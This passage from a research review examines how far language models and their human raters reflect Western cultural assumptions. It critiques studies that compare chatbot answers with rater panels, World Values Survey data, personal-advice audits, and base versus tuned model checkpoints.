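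They also counted participants, and found that 93.6% were American. They counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, to show how much the field depends on a few popular datasets. For example, a German credit dataset covering 1,000 people appeared in 13 papers, so it added 13,000 participants to the total. The count is a fair measure of that dependence, but not of how many different people researchers have studied.

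An earlier analysis of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, found that 73% of papers from 2016 to 2020 had Western samples. The researchers could identify the participants' countries in only 1,076 of 2,768 papers on human subjects. In 81.2% of cases, the participants lived in the country where the authors' institution was based. Researchers tend to recruit participants where they work, which helps explain how a field with many foreign-born researchers can still study mostly Westerners. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites an analysis of 200 papers from the two conferences, in which both authors and participants were mostly from the United States.

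The share of non-Western samples can change within a few years. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) notes that it rose at CHI from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020. In usable privacy and security research, it fell from 25% in 2017 to 21% in 2021.

None of these people rated a chatbot's answers, so the conference figures are only indirect evidence about training. They are more relevant to whether developers will later discover a shared assumption, since ten studies of politeness with only American participants would probably not reveal an assumption that Americans share.

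### NLPositionality

Santy and colleagues tested whether people elsewhere would judge the same material differently by recruiting 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, who took part online to learn how their answers compared with other people's. Some judged the social acceptability of 300 everyday actions, and others judged whether 300 statements were hate speech. The researchers averaged each demographic group's judgements of each item and calculated how closely these averages followed the labels in an existing dataset and the outputs of several models. The acceptability dataset was Social Chemistry, whose original raters were largely white, college-educated American women.

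| Where the volunteers had lived longest | Judgements | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
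| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align mainly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The table only partly supports the claim about Western people, because people from Confucian countries matched Social Chemistry better than people from Protestant Europe did.

A bigger problem is that the groups differ enormously in size. The volunteers from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 judgements per item, so their averages contain little noise. Latin Americans supplied about one, so their "average" was often a single person's opinion, and noise lowers correlations. If $k$ raters judge each item and the correlation between two raters is $a$, then

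$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{ka}{1+(k-1)a}}$$

Santy and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for each group, which can serve as a rough estimate of $a$. For the English-speaking countries, alpha was 0.51, so the square root is 0.98 and the true correlation with Social Chemistry is about 0.77. For Latin America, alpha was 0.33, so the square root is 0.57 and the true correlation is about 0.78. If the Latin American judgements were spread unevenly, so that the items they covered had 1.5 raters on average, that correlation would be 0.69. Either way, most or all of the gap could be noise. For African and Islamic countries, the correction gives a correlation above 1, which is impossible, so little can be learned from a group that small.

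The comparison by native language is more trustworthy, because people whose first language was not English made 2,157 of the judgements. The observed correlations with Social Chemistry were 0.76 for native speakers and 0.62 for the others. After the same correction, they are about 0.77 and 0.68, so a real difference probably remains. The corrected correlations with GPT-4's verdicts are almost the same for the two groups, at about 0.72 and 0.70.

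Several of the volunteers' disagreements followed gender, age or religion. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad on average, while men rated it as acceptable. Christians thought it good to go to church to practise one's religion, and people with no religion thought it only acceptable. A developer could have found disagreements like these by surveying people within Ohio.

### D3CODE

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) avoided unequal groups by recruiting at least 500 people from each of eight regions. In total, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive they found social media comments. Each person judged 40 comments, and at least three people from every region judged each of the 4,554 comments. The researchers then measured how closely raters agreed with others from their own region and with raters from elsewhere. In the table's last column, a ratio above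 1 means that people agreed more within their region than with people elsewhere.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
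| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| China and its neighbours | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

In most regions, people agreed significantly more with others from their region than with people from elsewhere. But two North Americans agreed only slightly more closely (0.14) than a North American and someone from another region did (0.11). Both figures are very low, partly because the researchers deliberately picked many comments that had divided earlier raters. Nearly all the disagreement on these comments was between individuals rather than between regions.

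The researchers also sorted the volunteers into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One group had a higher ratio (1.46) than any region, and another had a much lower one (0.75). Values can therefore predict judgements better than geography does, but not reliably.

Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender identity or a sexual orientation. Davani and colleagues give three examples of comments that four regions called offensive and four did not. The first was a complaint about transgender athletes and students. The Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while the Indian sphere, the Chinese sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. The second was a question about whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law, and the third was an accusation that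 a Christian politician's supporters were defending a child abuser. North America agreed with the Arab region on all three comments but with Western Europe on only one.

It would be tempting to read something into this, but each region's verdict may depend on only three people. Suppose that a comment is so ambiguous that everyone in the world has an even chance of calling it offensive. The probability that the eight regional majorities split four against four is then

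$$\binom{8}{4} \Big/ 2^8 = \frac{70}{256} \approx 27\%$$

Among thousands of comments, many such splits would occur by chance. The agreement figures are much better evidence than the examples because they draw on all the data.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these studies and the only one about chatbot answers. Before collecting their dataset, they had YouGov, a polling company, survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and professional translators put them into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each.

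Three of the answers expressed different values, which for most prompts varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of beliefs in many countries. One dimension runs from *traditional* values, which emphasise religion, to *secular-rational* ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Two of the three answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, and the third was balanced. The fourth answer was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

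Participants scored 0 for each traditional or survival answer they picked, 0.5 for each balanced one and 1 for each secular or self-expressive one. In all five countries, average scores were near the balanced middle, and substantial numbers of people fell clearly on each side of both dimensions. The differences between countries were not significant, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are well known for separating countries. Indians and Americans apparently differed much less in the travel tips they preferred than in their answers to the World Values Survey.

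The spread within countries is probably smaller than it looks. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these dimensions, or seven for each if they were equally common. If someone picked at random among the three answers, their average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a participant with no preference could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. But this noise largely cancels out in a country's average, so it does not explain why the countries were so similar.

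The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of the participants' scores. The models' scores should vary less than people's because each one averages over about three times as many prompts, but that does not explain why all 21 lean the same way.

This matters for training because models usually write the answers that raters compare, as they did for the Indonesian ratings in *IndoPref*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, but all four candidate answers may be secular. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, and 30% included one reflecting survival values. When they asked a model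 to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then trained models on both kinds of data to prefer each of the four values in turn. Models trained on the usual answers expressed the desired value hardly more often than before, while those trained on the diverse answers beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Drawing the usual answers from 21 different models did not help much.

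A rater pool can therefore appear to share an assumption that many of its members reject. Prompting a model for diverse values is an easy improvement, but the results still depend on what the model treats as diverse. In the Indonesian family dispute, it might produce a religious reply and a cautious one, neither suggesting that the man's uncles should have a say.

### Samples, averages and translation

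People who take part in online studies abroad are often younger, more educated and better at English than their compatriots. Davani and colleagues required fluent English and wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older. In sub-Saharan Africa only 10% were, and 60% were 30 or younger, compared with 31% in Oceania. Differences between these regions could therefore be partly generational. English-speaking graduates in Lagos or Jakarta may also resemble American raters more than their neighbours do, in which case the study would understate regional differences. Zhang and colleagues' survey is much less open to this objection, yet it found smaller differences between countries. But it used different questions, so the two results are hard to compare.

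People vary more within countries than between them, which is a good reason not to treat an Indonesian rater as a spokesman for Indonesia. It also means that a value that divides Americans is not an assumption they all share, though the young graduates a developer hires may share it. In that case, a nationally representative American panel might expose the assumption as well as a foreign panel would.

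Small differences between countries can still change what a chatbot learns, even when nationality explains little of the variance in raters' choices. Suppose that 55% of raters in one country prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 45% in another. In a pool drawn equally from both, nationality explains only 1% of the variance. But a developer that followed each country's majority would train its chatbot to give answer A in the first country and answer B in the second. Demographic labels can likewise have weak predictive power and still mark differences that matter.

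In all such comparisons, translating the material may change it, as when a translator renders *malu* as "shame", but leaving it in English means that some people may judge comments they have not fully understood. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for raters in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese sphere. It seems unlikely that comments about American politics were clearer to raters in sub-Saharan Africa than to those in North America. Raters had to declare fluent English to take part, so some may have been reluctant to admit that they did not understand a comment.

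Using English material also limits which assumptions a study can reveal. Davani and colleagues point out that English comments probably contain little about the celebrations, politics and social groups of other regions, and they did not analyse categories such as caste. Santy and colleagues mention "presstitute", an insult for journalists in India that a tool built around American speech may miss. A panel in Delhi would recognise the word immediately, but a study would show this only if the word were among the items the panel judged.

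## Comparisons of chatbot answers with surveys of national values

Surveys of national values avoid some of these problems. The World Values Survey interviews representative samples of adults in dozens of countries, usually at home and in their own languages, on topics including family, religion, authority and trust. Researchers can put the same questions to a chatbot and see whose answers its own most resemble. This provides an outside perspective even though the respondents never judge the chatbot's replies. The offers that foragers and herders made in bargaining experiments provided a similar perspective for psychologists who had mostly studied students.

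### How the comparison works

One statement in the World Values Survey questionnaire is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). To compare a chatbot with these people, a researcher typically does the following:

1. She gives the model the statement and the five options, often many times or in several wordings, and averages its answers.
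2. She averages the answers of each country's respondents.
3. She rescales both averages, for example from 0 to 1, so that questions with four options and questions with ten count equally.
4. She combines the differences on all the questions into one distance for each country.

If $m_i$ is the model's rescaled answer to question $i$, and $c_i$ is the country's, a common measure of distance over $n$ questions is

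$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - c_i)^2}$$

If the model scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 on three questions, it is 0.10 away from Country A, which averages 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, and 0.34 away from Country B, which averages 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

Averages hide disagreement, because a country split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement has the same average as one where everyone is neutral. Some researchers therefore compare the whole spread of answers, as Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) do in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. One way is to calculate how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the country's. If the model always answers 3 on a five-point scale and the country splits evenly between 1 and 5, every answer has to move 2 steps out of a possible 4, a distance of 0.5.

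Distances can also mislead when a model gives middling answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will seem to match any country well if that country's averages are near the middle, even if the model has learned nothing about it.

### Early results with GPT models

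In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, collected by the World Values Survey between 2017 and early 2022. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

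For each nation, Atari and colleagues calculated the correlation between GPT's answers and the national averages across all the variables. They compared these correlations with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the 65 nations. GPT's answers tended to match a nation less well the more culturally distant it was from the United States (r = −0.70), and this distance accounted for about half of the variation in how well they matched.

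Income per person and the United Nations' index of human development were even better predictors of a nation's similarity to GPT, each with a correlation of 0.85. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) used 47 survey questions and 64 countries or territories to try to separate the effects of the five parts of the WEIRD label. National income was the best predictor of how well an older model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, matched a population. Being Western also made a difference, but education, industry and democracy had no reliable effect once the other factors were taken into account. The model matched East Asia and Russia fairly well. If this holds for other models, a developer who adds a panel in Tokyo to an American rater pool will still miss many of the people whom the model matches worst.

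Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was unlike any human population in some respects. They condensed the 262 variables into a smaller number of composite scales, ranked by how much variation each captured. GPT was near the WEIRD nations on the top two scales, but it was an outlier among all the nations on the third and fourth. So GPT may resemble Americans more than any other population without resembling them closely. Some of a chatbot's strange answers may not reflect any population's assumptions, and Americans could notice those as easily as Indonesians could.

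Two further tests did not use the survey. In the first, GPT had to say which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belonged together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the second test, Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". Like people in WEIRD societies, it mostly gave personal characteristics and fewer family ties and social roles. This test is especially useful because the question has a right answer, regardless of what values a chatbot ought to have. Most people in the world do not live in WEIRD societies, so GPT described the average person incorrectly.

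*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for comparing chatbot answers with those of people in many countries. It contains questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, along with people's answers. Later studies, including some critical ones, have reused it.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five GPT models released over four years. They asked each model the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map of cultural values, which places countries on the same two dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used for chatbot answers. They told the models to answer as "an average human being", and repeated the questions with nine similar phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen" (GPT-3 got only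 one wording). They then measured each model's distance on the map from each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

All five models leaned towards self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity, but they differed in how traditional or secular their answers were. As in the "I am" test, the instruction made the task partly factual, because the models had to predict how an average human being would answer. GPT-4o predicted poorly, since its answers resembled those of the average Finn, who is not much like the average human being.

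Tao and colleagues also tried naming a country, by telling the model to answer as an average person born and living there.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

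When the prompt named no country, the newest model's answers were no closer to those of the world's populations than the oldest model's. Naming a country helped more in the later models. For Jordan, it reduced GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers resembled those of Finns, but its answers as a Finn did not. A close match between a model's default answers and a country's therefore does not show that the model can accurately portray that country's values.

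### Questions in the survey's own languages

These results come mostly from prompts in English. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini to rate 13 kinds of behaviour, from fare-dodging to euthanasia, between 1 (never justifiable) and 10 (always justifiable). They used the languages in which interviewers had surveyed each country, asked every question ten times in each language, and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted each language by its share of the interviews.

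The model's answers varied considerably by language, but they still most closely matched those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also showed smaller differences between WEIRD and other countries than the surveys did.

Part of this similarity comes from the method. Interviews in Argentina, Chile and Mexico were all in Spanish, so the same model answers represent all three countries. English answers make up 86% of Kenya's score, so it must be close to Australia's. Still, a Kenyan who writes to a chatbot in English without mentioning Kenya would get much the same answers as an Australian.

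The pattern also depended on the subject:

- On cheating, such as evading taxes or taking bribes, the model condemned everything almost everywhere, more strictly than most populations do.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries.
- On political violence, it was more permissive than people are, and its answers differed more between countries than people's do.

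The middle result is the closest to a Western assumption, but Vicario and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In one passage they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries. Elsewhere they say that WEIRD countries are more accepting of these behaviours and that the model's answers move towards that range, which would make it more permissive. The second description fits their overall argument better. The results on cheating and political violence do not resemble the views of any particular culture, which again suggests that some of a model's peculiarities do not come from a culture.

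The language of a prompt can also change a chatbot's advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes a test in which models were given the same information about a friend's low mood in English or Chinese. In English, they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people.

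### An audit of personal advice

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" Many closely resemble the Indonesian family dispute. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career six months after the wedding. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad, but ageing parents need support.

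The supposed users came from ten countries. For nine of these, the models received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. The models gave 840 answers in total. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family, community or authority first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting the user's own wishes first).

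Jeripity Venkata compared the average of the two scores with an *anchor*, the country's average answer to one question in the World Values Survey, rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

$$\text{anchor} = 1 + 4\times\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \text{advice score} - \text{anchor}$$

Here $x$ is the country's average, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the ends of the survey question's scale. In the preprint's example of the Indian woman whose husband wants her to stop working, if the advice scores 3.9 and India's anchor is 2.08, the gap is 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82, so the advice is more individualist than Indian opinion.

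The average gap across all 840 answers was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had almost the same gap, and Gemini's was lower (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85). Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded.

The preprint's example uses the wrong anchor for India. The 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions, but the preprint's table gives 1.00 for this dilemma, so the gap should be +2.90. The table's anchors reproduce the overall gap of +0.76, so the analysis evidently used them and the mistake is in the example.

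A more serious problem is that four of the five question codes in the preprint belong to different questions. The career dilemma's anchor is supposed to measure attitudes to women's roles, but its code, Q75, is for confidence in universities. The code given for divorce, Q45, is for whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and Vicario and colleagues list divorce as Q185. The code given for questioning authority, Q71, is for confidence in the government, and the one for obedience, Q31, is for whether men make better business executives than women. Only the code for religion is right. The labels in the World Values Survey's data files agree with the questionnaire, for example on Q45 in the United States file and Q71 in the Cyprus file.

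The preprint may have only misprinted the codes, but its analysis seems to have used the wrong questions. On Q71, the anchors put China at the collectivist extreme and Mexico at the individualist one. That would be odd for a question about questioning authority in general, but it is plausible for one about confidence in the government.

The scales don't match either. Several anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Jeripity Venkata says these countries' averages are at the very end of the survey scale, but this would require everyone in the country to give the same extreme answer. More probably, the calculation rescaled each question so that the lowest country average became 1 and the highest became 5. An anchor of 1 would then mean "the most collectivist country", while an advice score of 1 means "strongly collectivist advice", so subtracting one from the other would make little sense.

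The next table gives averages over the ten dilemmas, calculated from the preprint's published tables. Because of rounding, the columns do not always subtract exactly.

| Country | Average anchor | Average advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
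| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

Users in China, Mexico and Japan received advice with almost the same score, so the differences between their gaps come from their anchors. Japan's negative gap is therefore poor evidence that the models stereotype the Japanese. Even Americans apparently received advice 0.6 points more individualist than their own values, so some of the overall gap probably comes from the mismatch between the scales. The preprint singles out Nigeria and India as having the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India.

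### What remains of the audit

The advice scores don't depend on the anchors. They were clearly on the individualist side of the midpoint for every country except India. The models gave Indians balanced advice, scoring about 3.0, whether the prompt was in Hindi or in English with India named.

Naming the country in a prompt written in the local language also made the advice less individualist in seven of the nine countries. The score for Mexico fell from 4.05 to 3.52, and the score for Japan from 3.90 to 3.63. The scores for Germany and Brazil rose slightly. This resembles the results of Tao and colleagues, and it is more persuasive than the gaps because the answers being compared are to the same dilemmas in the same language.

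The scores depend on two judge models, whose ratings correlated moderately (0.575) and which may both share the assumption under test. Jeripity Venkata worries that this could inflate the scores. It could also lower them, because a judge that takes autonomy for granted might read "talk to your parents, but the decision is yours" as balanced advice and give it a 3. Agreement between the judges, like agreement between raters, can't rule out either error, since they may agree because they share the assumption. Scores from people in each country would be a better check, and the preprint recommends collecting them.

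The judges also knew each user's country and might have adjusted their scores to suit it. The Nigerian prompts partly test this. English served as Nigeria's local language, so the Nigerian prompts that didn't name a country were identical to the American ones. The judges gave the answers an average of 4.17 when told that the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when told that the user was American, which suggests that knowing the country had little effect, at least in this case.

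The audit is a single-author preprint that uses only ten dilemmas. Its 840 answers are less informative than their number suggests, because all the answers to one dilemma depend on the same details. In every dilemma, one person who wants or fears something asks what to do, usually against the wishes of a family or superior. The advice might have been different if someone on the other side had asked, such as a father who wants to make his daughter listen.

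### Unstable answers and forced choices

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether a model has stable cultural values to measure. They gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models from different companies. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option, neither of which should matter. The change of format often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

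If reversing the order of the answer options can shift a model's answers by more than countries usually differ, a ranking based on one format may be largely accidental. Atari and colleagues sampled many answers, and Tao and colleagues varied the description of the respondent, but repeating a question in the same format does not remove errors caused by that format.

Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models might reveal indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in pairs, for example one in an individualist tone and the other in a collectivist tone, and asked the five models which applicant they preferred. Preferences changed when the models had to give reasons before their rating, or when they played a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

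These changes are less damaging than the effects of reordering. A career coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter, and people also change their minds when they have to explain themselves. The researchers would have needed to test people with the same variations to show that models are unusually unstable.

Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between, say, saving people in one country and saving people in another, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries in their best-known example. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model again preferred some countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time.

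A survey that leaves out "it depends" may produce a preference that the model would not otherwise express. But a model that gives this neutral answer may still have leanings, since it may have learned that this is the acceptable reply to such a question. A chatbot also can't always remain neutral when it advises a man on whether to break with his relatives, and in such cases its forced choice on a survey may be a better guide to its behaviour than a neutral answer.

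Khan and colleagues are also pessimistic about telling a model to answer as someone from a given country. Even with prompts optimised on some of the human answers, the models were on average 1.94 times as far from the human populations as those populations were from each other. With a simpler prompt, the ratio was 6.14.

The lower figure may be less alarming than it looks. Country averages lie close together because averaging removes the differences between individuals, while a model that picks one option per question is more like a single respondent. If individuals' answers have a standard deviation of about 0.3 around their country's average, and country averages one of 0.114, a randomly chosen person would typically be

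$$\frac{0.3}{0.114\times\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.9$$

times as far from her own country's average as two countries are from each other. By this standard, most Indonesians would also fail to represent Indonesia. The calculation is rough, since the 0.3 is an assumption, and it does not explain the ratio of 6.14.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few questions can support broad conclusions. They grouped countries by one or two of six cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. The match was hardly better than chance, for people as well as for models. A model that gives individualist advice may therefore not share Americans' views on authority or religion. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results, but they do not conclude that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

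### National averages as a standard for advice

Even a perfectly measured gap between a chatbot's answers and survey results would not show that the chatbot had given someone bad advice. Surveys record what people think of divorce in general, while a woman in an unhappy marriage wants to know what she should do. Many people who disapprove of divorce would still tell their sister to leave a cruel husband. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit measures how models behave rather than what users in each country want.

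Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to value surveys are related to how they behave, but that nobody can assume the same of a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution about people's survey answers too, since Indians and Americans preferred rather similar chatbot answers despite reporting different values in surveys.

A national average also leaves out disagreement within the country. If 60% of a country thinks that the eldest child must stay with ageing parents, a chatbot that always gives this advice will match the majority view but give the other 40% advice they don't agree with. Chatbot users may be more likely than their neighbours to belong to that minority, because they are probably younger and better educated. Measuring the gap between a chatbot's answers and the national average does not settle whether developers should try to close it.

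National averages are a much better standard for questions of fact. If a chatbot misstates how most Jordanians feel about respect for authority, a survey can show the error. GPT's misjudgments of "an average human being" are errors of this kind, so those results hold whatever one thinks about values.

### Findings that survive the objections

Studies have found fairly consistently that GPT models generally resemble people in rich, mostly Western countries. These studies used 262 variables, 47 questions, ten questions in various wordings, and 13 moral questions in dozens of languages, and they measured similarity in different ways. Reordering the options could have distorted any one of them, but the distortions would be unlikely to all favour the same countries.

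The evidence is weaker for newer models and other companies. The studies led by Atari, Qi, Tao and Vicario all tested OpenAI models from the GPT-4o generation or earlier. The audit covers later models from three companies, but its comparison with national values is unreliable. The best evidence beyond OpenAI's models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that nearly all of 21 models gave secular and self-expressive answers in English. This evidence is stronger because it comes from replies to ordinary requests and does not depend on survey formats.

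More precise claims have less support. It would be unwise to rely on the claim that GPT-4o's answers are closer to Finland's than to the Netherlands', or that its advice differs from local opinion by three-quarters of a point. Tao and colleagues and the audit both found that naming a country often moves a model's answers in the expected direction, but doing so can also make them worse.

None of this shows that the raters' assumptions caused the resemblance, since the text a base model learns from could also have produced it. Not every gap is evidence of a *shared* assumption either, since Americans and Nigerians can differ on average over a question that also divides Americans. Measures of overall distance combine such questions with questions on which nearly all Americans agree.

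A developer could use survey data to find some shared assumptions without an outside panel. It could list the questions on which nearly everyone in its raters' countries gives the same answer and people elsewhere answer differently, and then test the chatbot on those. This method would still depend on the outsiders who answered the survey, and it would find only assumptions that the survey's designers had thought to ask about.

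## Comparisons of models before and after training on human judgements

A developer who wants to change a chatbot's Western assumptions has reason to find out whether they came from the text corpus or from the raters who trained it. Using different raters might avoid assumptions that the original raters introduced, but it is less clear that new raters could train out assumptions the model learned from the text.

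Researchers usually investigate this by asking a base model and the chatbot built from it the same questions. Some developers also release *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved after each training stage, so researchers can see when the answers changed.

The difference between the two sets of answers is the combined effect of everything the developer did in between, including the raters' choices, the guidelines, the selection of prompts, and demonstrations that other models often wrote. Some of the difference may also come from the question format, because base models continue a text instead of answering it. Even a real change doesn't necessarily mean that the trainers added anything new, since a base model can imitate many kinds of people and training may just make it settle on one of them.

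### Which countries models mention

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life. They put the questions to eight chatbots in 24 languages. The questions did not name a place, so the chatbots had to choose one. Another model recorded which countries each answer mentioned.

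The chatbots chose a country where the language of the question is official between 43% and 78% of the time, depending on the model. Among the other countries, five chatbots mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally. When the questions were in Indonesian, the chatbots chose Indonesia about three times in four, and in the remaining cases they chose Japan more often than the United States.

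These counts show which countries the models use as examples, but not which values their answers endorse. A chatbot could describe Japanese family life at length and still advise the man in the Indonesian family dispute to put his own preferences first.

To find out where the pattern came from, the researchers compared eight base models with their tuned versions, in English only. They conclude that tuning concentrates the answers on the United States and Japan. Their raw counts are misleading because the base models failed to answer an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with only 13 for the tuned models. The next table therefore divides the published counts by the number of questions answered.

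| Mentions per 100 answered questions | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 | 26 |
| United States | 28 | 26 |
| India | 14 | 7 |
| China, in the three Qwen models | 4 | 16 |
| China, in the five other models | 8 | 2 |

After this correction, mentions of Japan still nearly double, but mentions of the United States do not rise on average. They rise in three of the eight models and fall in five.

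The researchers then looked at OLMo, a family of models with published checkpoints. Training on demonstrations comes before preference training. The two OLMo-3 models share a base model.

| Mentions per 100 answered questions | Country | Base | After demonstrations | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
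| | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Japan | 5 | 37 | 34 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 26 |

Most of the change happened during training on demonstrations, and later training did not undo it. The format of the questions probably doesn't explain the change, because the United States and Japan also featured heavily when the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the prompt written for base models.

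The raters' culture probably doesn't explain the interest in Japan, since nothing suggests that Japanese people wrote most of the demonstrations. Perhaps the people and models who wrote them tend to think of Japan when they need an example of a distinctive culture. That would also be a shared habit, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The text corpus also seems to matter. The eight chatbots tended to mention more countries in languages that made up a larger share of a big collection of web pages (a rank correlation of 0.84).

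### Dialects, languages and national opinions

An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), compared two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven tuned models built from them. The comparison covered opinions as well as abilities.

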